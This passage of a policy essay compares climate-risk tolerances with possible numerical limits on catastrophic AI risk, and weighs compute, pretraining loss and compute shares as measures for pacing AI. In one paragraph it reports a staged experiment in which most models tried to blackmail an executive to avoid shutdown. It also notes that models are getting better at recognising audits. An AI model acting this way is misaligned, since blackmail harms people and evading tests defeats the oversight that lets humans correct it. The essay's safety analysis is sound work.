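Comparing risks of equal severity can turn the comparison into an argument for stricter limits. Suppose societies tolerate Ord's one in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe from climate change over a century, and apply the same limit to AI. Developers would then have to reduce the AI risk that Ord estimates by a factor of 100. The resulting limit, about one in 100,000 per year, is 1,000 times the highest risk in Russell's range. Halstead's climate estimate, if we treat it as covering a century, gives a limit of one in ten million per year, which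 is ten times the highest risk in Russell's range. Climate odds of matched severity would therefore support a limit well below a 10 percent risk from AI, but looser than Russell's.

This conclusion depends on how dangerous AI is. Someone who puts the existential risk from AI at one in 10,000 over a century could adopt the limit from Ord's climate estimate and find that the risk from AI is already a tenth of that limit.

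The argument for stricter limits is also mostly implicit in the literature. Chatonsky writes that the worst outcome from AI would be harder to reverse than severe climate change, and could come much sooner. He wants societies to treat AI as a "high-stakes prevention bet", but mentions no climate odds and proposes no numerical limit. Russell tightens his limit as the harm grows, but he starts from nuclear power rather than climate targets.

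Others treat climate policy as a warning rather than a standard. The climate writers who compare carbon budgets with bridges and aircraft do so openly, because they think the climate odds are themselves unacceptable. Dahlgren does so implicitly, hoping that people will handle AI safety better than climate change. She thinks workable fixes already exist for both problems, but governments and the public lack the political will to carry them out. Chatonsky proposes an AI version of the IPCC that would report perhaps every six months, which borrows an institution from climate policy rather than its odds.

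Russell's description of the industry supports the warning too. Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm", but that competitors would overtake any company that did so alone and investors would remove its chief executive. If he is right, AI companies face the same difficulty in acting alone that has helped keep emissions high.

Treating the climate odds as a warning fits their history best, because governments never chose one in three or one in five as a tolerable chance of catastrophe. But this leaves AI regulators without a numerical limit for the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to weigh AI's harms and benefits directly, since perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits. Few regulators have done this systematically. Shipping regulators used a ratio from aviation to work out how much benefit should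 outweigh the risk of one death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

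## Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Loss of control over AI could happen suddenly, leave little time to correct mistakes, and come from systems that nobody has built yet. These differences from climate change are reasons for a stricter limit on AI. AI's potential benefits are a reason for a looser one, but only if delay would do little to reduce the risk. Two other differences mainly make the comparison less reliable: the odds of AI catastrophe are mostly judgements, and no measured quantity tracks the danger as closely as total CO2 emissions track warming.

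### Odds from measurement and odds from judgement

The odds of passing 3°C come from physics, 150 years of temperature records and evidence about past climates, such as ice cores, whereas the odds of an AI catastrophe come mostly from asking people what they think. Chatonsky writes that nobody can reliably verify whether a capable system is aligned with people's intentions or only behaves well under the conditions developers tested. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus to rapid technological change.

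Climate odds also come with a stated policy assumption. UNEP publishes separate figures for current policies and for pledges, while AI estimates seldom come with such an assumption. Dahlgren quotes an exception, the physicist Max Tegmark, who puts the chance of losing control at "definitely over 90%" if companies are allowed to launch superintelligent systems without anything like a drug regulator's approval. To judge a proposed rule, we would also need his estimate with such a regulator in place.

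However, the odds of a climate catastrophe are also judgements. Measurements can support an estimate of the chance of reaching a given temperature, but Halstead and Ord had to judge how likely that temperature is to end in catastrophe, and their overall estimates differ by a factor of 100. Ord's figures for climate and AI are therefore both judgements. The contrast between measurement and judgement applies mainly when people compare AI odds with the chance of missing the 2°C target.

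It is still unclear how anyone could apply a limit to a risk that nobody can measure. Suppose a regulator allows a one in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe from AI over a century. One expert puts the risk at one in ten and another at one in 10,000. If the regulator trusts them equally, the average estimate is about one in 20, or 50 times the limit. To get the average below the limit, the regulator would have to be more than 99 percent sure that the second expert is right.

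A tolerance can therefore still be useful as a standard of proof for people who say the risk is low. Chatonsky wants them to bear the burden of proof. But the same arithmetic would let anyone block a technology by announcing a high risk estimate, so pessimists need some evidence too. For AI, some comes from a 2025 experiment Chatonsky describes, in which Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in a simulated workplace and threatened to shut them down. Most tried to blackmail the executive responsible. This is a reason not to dismiss high estimates, although a staged test cannot show how often a real system would do the same.

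The regulator still has to decide how much to trust each expert, and no measurement can settle that. This is mainly a reason to trust the comparison less. It also supports a wider safety margin for AI, since a regulator who may be wrong by a factor of 1,000 cannot safely aim just below the limit.

### Gradual harm and points of no return

A carbon budget with a 67 percent chance of keeping warming below 2°C has a one in three chance of failing, but it would usually miss by only a tenth or two of a degree, which makes that chance easier to tolerate.

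People often picture loss of control over AI as crossing a threshold. Dahlgren compares climate tipping points with the point at which AI systems begin to improve themselves and progress speeds up sharply. If there is such a point, passing it by a little could be as bad as passing it by a lot, and a one in three chance of failure would mean the same chance of the worst outcome.

Climate change also has thresholds, such as the possible collapse of the Atlantic circulation. But they lie at different temperatures, and many of the changes they trigger take decades or centuries, so the total harm still rises fairly steadily with warming. No known climate threshold would by itself end people's ability to respond.

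A threshold in an unknown place can also look like a steady rise in risk before anyone reaches it. Suppose developers will lose control at one of ten successive levels of capability, and each level is equally likely, so each starts with a one in ten chance. Stated odds make sense here, as they do for warming. But if developers pass five levels safely, only five candidates remain, and the chance of losing control at the sixth is one in five. The risk at the next level has doubled, even though the good safety record makes it look safer.

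In other accounts of AI harm, there is no single turning point. Companies and governments hand AI more and more decisions because it makes them faster or more cheaply, until people can no longer take those decisions back. A target that governments revise every year might suit this kind of harm. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers some relevant figures, including how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how well the company oversees AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Neither figure would show when handing over more work becomes irreversible.

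If harm from AI has a threshold, there is reason to set a stricter AI limit than the climate odds would suggest, and less reason if the harm is gradual. A regulator who doesn't know which is the case has good reason to plan for a threshold, because they can relax a limit that proves too strict but may not be able to regain control of AI.

### Time to notice and correct a mistake

Between annual reviews of climate policy, emissions at today's rate add about 0.02°C to peak warming. AI changes much more in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI evaluation group METR, measured models' "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the models complete half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks, most of which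 involve software.

The time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year. If that continued, a year after a model managed 27-hour tasks, its successor would manage tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Even if an expert panel reported every six months, as Chatonsky proposes, the time horizon would triple between reports.

A tenfold longer time horizon doesn't make a model ten times as capable or dangerous. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) points out that if capability rose in proportion to the time horizon, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all earlier progress in AI. But the trend suggests that a safety test can become outdated within months.

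Some mistakes with AI are easier to correct than mistakes with the climate. A company can withdraw a model within hours, whereas much of the CO2 from a power station stays in the air for centuries. For harms that end when someone switches a model off, this might justify a looser limit than the one for warming.

Other mistakes with AI are hard to reverse. Nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public or stolen. Researchers will still know a better training method after a company withdraws the model that used it. If people have lost control of a system, they may be unable to switch it off. Climate change does harm slowly and takes a long time to reverse, whereas a mistake with AI may be quick to reverse at first and then suddenly become irreversible.

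For the worst AI outcomes, the faster pace of AI is a reason for a stricter limit and an earlier decision. A regulator that needs a year to agree on a rule and enforce it would have to set the limit at least a year of progress short of the danger. For warming, a year's margin would be about 0.02°C.

### Existing fuels and unbuilt systems

Fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy, so reducing climate risk means replacing what people already depend on. Some of the risk is also unavoidable because it comes from CO2 already in the air.

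The most dangerous AI systems may not exist yet. If so, people could avoid their risks by not building them, and still keep the AI they already use. A society that tolerates a climate risk because removing it would disrupt hospitals, farms and homes would not necessarily accept the same risk from something new. This is a reason for a stricter limit on future AI systems.

Delaying AI also has a downside, since new systems might, for example, cure diseases. If they would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, a one-year delay would result in six million more deaths. Extinction would kill the 8.2 billion people alive today, so a one in 1,400 chance of extinction also amounts to about six million expected deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 1,400.

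| Chance of extinction from AI without delay | Share of the risk that a one-year delay must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Less than 1% |
| 1 in 100 | About 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 73% |
| 1 in 10,000 | No delay could remove enough |

People who put the risk of AI catastrophe at one in ten will disagree about delaying AI development with people who put it at one in 10,000, even if they value lives equally. They may also disagree about what a delay would achieve. Developers might remove a large share of the risk if they spent a year learning to monitor their systems, but the delay might remove none of it if a less careful rival caught up. The benefits of AI do support a looser limit on risk in some cases, but neither the size of the risk nor the effect of a delay depends on the odds of missing 2°C.

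### Who bears the risk and who decides

Billions of people benefit directly from fossil fuels, though unequally, and much of the harm falls on poor countries and later generations. Billions may also benefit from AI, but the first and largest profits from a new model go to the company that owns it, while a risk of extinction falls on everyone, including people who never use AI.

The climate odds depend on decisions by nearly 200 governments and countless companies and households, while a much smaller group decides how fast the most advanced AI develops. This makes it harder to argue that the public has accepted the risk from AI, which supports a stricter limit for AI. Governments have struggled to cut emissions partly because so many countries have to cooperate, but this is a weaker excuse for inaction on AI because agreement among a few companies should be easier.

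Competition can prevent agreement even within a small group, as Russell describes, and new competitors may appear. But there are some signs of cooperation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Altman as writing that AI companies agreed in an accord with the White House to establish standards and best practices for safety. Such an agreement needs something that all the companies can measure.

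### Looking for AI's equivalent of a tonne of CO2

Total CO2 emissions are unusually well suited to a numerical limit. Each tonne causes about the same warming no matter who emits it or when, outsiders can estimate emissions from fuel use, and scientists know roughly how much warming a given total causes. AI researchers have proposed several counterparts, but each lacks at least one of these features.

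Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, seems the most natural candidate because companies can count it and more of it usually produces a more capable model. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models were more capable than any before them, so a limit of 10²⁶ operations would not have prevented their training.

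If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, developers could train an equally capable model with a ninth of the compute after two years, so a fixed limit on compute would quickly become too loose. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the compute behind these models have typically been too high. In climate terms, it is as if each tonne of CO2 caused more warming every year and outsiders could not count the tonnes accurately. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so tracking it is still useful.

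In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for measuring pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. A lower loss means a better model, whether the improvement came from more compute or better algorithms. Perplexity expresses the same quantity in another way.

Pachocki's proposal is the closest thing AI has to a carbon budget. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage. Developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They would then set further limits. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.7, but does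 not know what they will be. He also expects current ways of auditing models to work less well as models get better at recognising tests.

OpenAI published the loss for 13 models. From these figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of text for the test.

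Loss is also an incomplete measure of a model's capability. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and actions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were roughly equal. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that loss also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If CO2 worked this way, two worlds with the same total emissions could have very different temperatures.

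A limit on loss could also change how companies develop AI. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that developers would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would use the wait to find better training methods. If they later lifted the limit, progress could jump.

Companies' figures are also hard to compare, because companies usually report a model's loss, or prediction error, per token. Tokens are the small pieces into which a model divides text, and Davidmanheim says Anthropic's models use many more of them per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900 units. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token will be about 0.69 and 0.53.

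| | Error per token | Error per word |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 1,300 tokens | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Model with 1,700 tokens | 0.53 | 0.90 |

The second model looks much better per token, although the two are equally good. Defenders of the proposal replied that this is easy to adjust for, and measuring error per word would solve most of the problem.

Deliberate manipulation would be harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that developers could surely build an extremely capable model without the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text poorly, so its loss would make it look weaker than it is. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives, unless a company sabotages it. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit on loss would be good, but not as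 good as other ways of slowing development.

Measuring capability directly avoids some of these problems, but Lewis argues that no scale for it works like degrees Celsius. Each extra degree is the same amount of warming, whereas nobody knows whether two equal gains on an AI test are equal gains in capability. The evidence that progress has accelerated can also depend on the measure used. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures.

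Lewis's objection is a bigger problem for an AI budget than for a simple limit. To tell whether a model has passed a limit, a regulator only needs to rank models by capability, and test scores are often good enough for that. A budget also has to show how much room remains, which requires units of equal size. Even a perfect capability scale would not measure danger, because safeguards, users and a model's aims all affect how much harm the model does.

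Regulators could instead limit how quickly companies advance. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose reducing the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 percent, and serving customers takes up 51 percent. This resembles a cap on yearly emissions more than a carbon budget, because it slows progress without setting a stopping point.

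Auditors would also need to know what counts as work on capabilities. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) think the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect definition and would rather count too much than too little. Dean and Larsen warn that their basic auditing method would not withstand determined cheating, but estimate that extra checks could keep the error to about 6 percent. That would make compute shares one of the easier quantities to verify, but nobody knows how much a given share adds to the risk of catastrophe.

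AI has no equivalent to CO2, so regulators cannot calculate a budget that gives a chosen chance of success, as climate scientists do for carbon. This does not show that AI limits should be stricter or looser. Regulators could still set a limit, as the European Union did with 2°C more than a decade before researchers worked out the corresponding carbon budgets. At the current pace of AI progress, regulators may not have a decade to wait for a better measure.

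### What AI regulators can borrow

The form of a climate target can be useful for AI even if its odds are not. A full target combines four things, and AI has at most parts of them.

| Part | Climate | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated limit | 1.5 and 2°C, in a treaty | Companies' own thresholds; Pachocki's common limit is a proposal |
| Stated confidence level | Usually 50 or 67%, supplied by scientists | No common figure |
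| Measured quantity | Total CO2 emissions | Several candidates, none closely tied to danger |
| Yearly public revision | Published data, methods and budgets | Separate disclosures, with important evidence withheld |

An AI target of this form could require developers to stop at an agreed level of capability until independent evaluators were, for example, 99 percent confident that people could detect and stop dangerous behaviour in more capable models. That confidence would still be a judgement, but the evaluators could publish predictions about smaller failures, such as how often a monitoring system will miss a harmful action, and let outsiders check how often they were right.

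Each limit in a series would need much higher confidence than climate targets usually have. Suppose developers pass five limits in turn, and safeguard failures at each limit are independent of failures at the others.

| Confidence at each limit | Chance that safeguards hold at all five |
|---|---|
| 67% | 14% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% |

If each limit in the series had a 67 percent chance of holding, at least one failure would be far more likely than not. Even at 99 percent, the chance of a failure would be about one in 20. Failures might be related, which would change these odds, but regulators would still have to consider the whole series and not just the next model.

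Publicly revising estimates may be the easiest climate practice to borrow, but confidentiality makes it harder for AI. Climate scientists publish their data and methods, so anyone can follow how a carbon budget has shrunk, whereas AI companies worry that openness helps their competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot fully check how it reached them.

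There has been some progress. OpenAI published its loss figures even though they show competitors where it stands, and Anthropic responded with its own. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessors have. Chatonsky wants an international panel to develop shared tests and common definitions of dangerous capability. Such a panel could check confidential evidence and publish its verdict and any disagreement among its members. Because models change quickly, it would need to report more than once a year.

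### How a target can fail by moving its goal

A target can become easier to meet without appearing to change. For example, UNEP's new 1.5°C pathway narrowed the gap to countries' pledges by over a third without any further promises from them. UNEP explained the change openly, but a reader who saw only the smaller gap could mistake it for progress.

Regulators could weaken an AI target just as easily. They could raise the capability limit after a model passes it, accept a lower confidence level, or define the safety milestone so loosely that companies have already reached it. Pachocki calls for a "concrete milestone", but Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody yet knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue. Companies that had waited for months without such evidence would have a strong incentive to accept weaker evidence.

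The scale can also change. Lewis notes that GPT-5's score on Epoch AI's capability index was originally 2.7 and is now 150, only because Epoch changed how it sets the scale. A rule that referred to a score would have to specify the index version, or a purely technical revision could change what the rule allows.

Regulators cannot freeze a target, because new evidence may show that it was too strict or too lax. If they change it, they could keep the old limit in every later report, show which models passed it, and state who approved the change and why. They could also require a waiting period before a looser limit takes effect, so that a company could not get the rule changed for a model it had already finished.

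Such rules would matter more for AI than for climate. After governments miss the 1.5°C target, they can still reduce the harm by preventing the next tenth of a degree of warming. If an AI limit marks a point of no return, raising the limit after a model has crossed it would not protect anyone.
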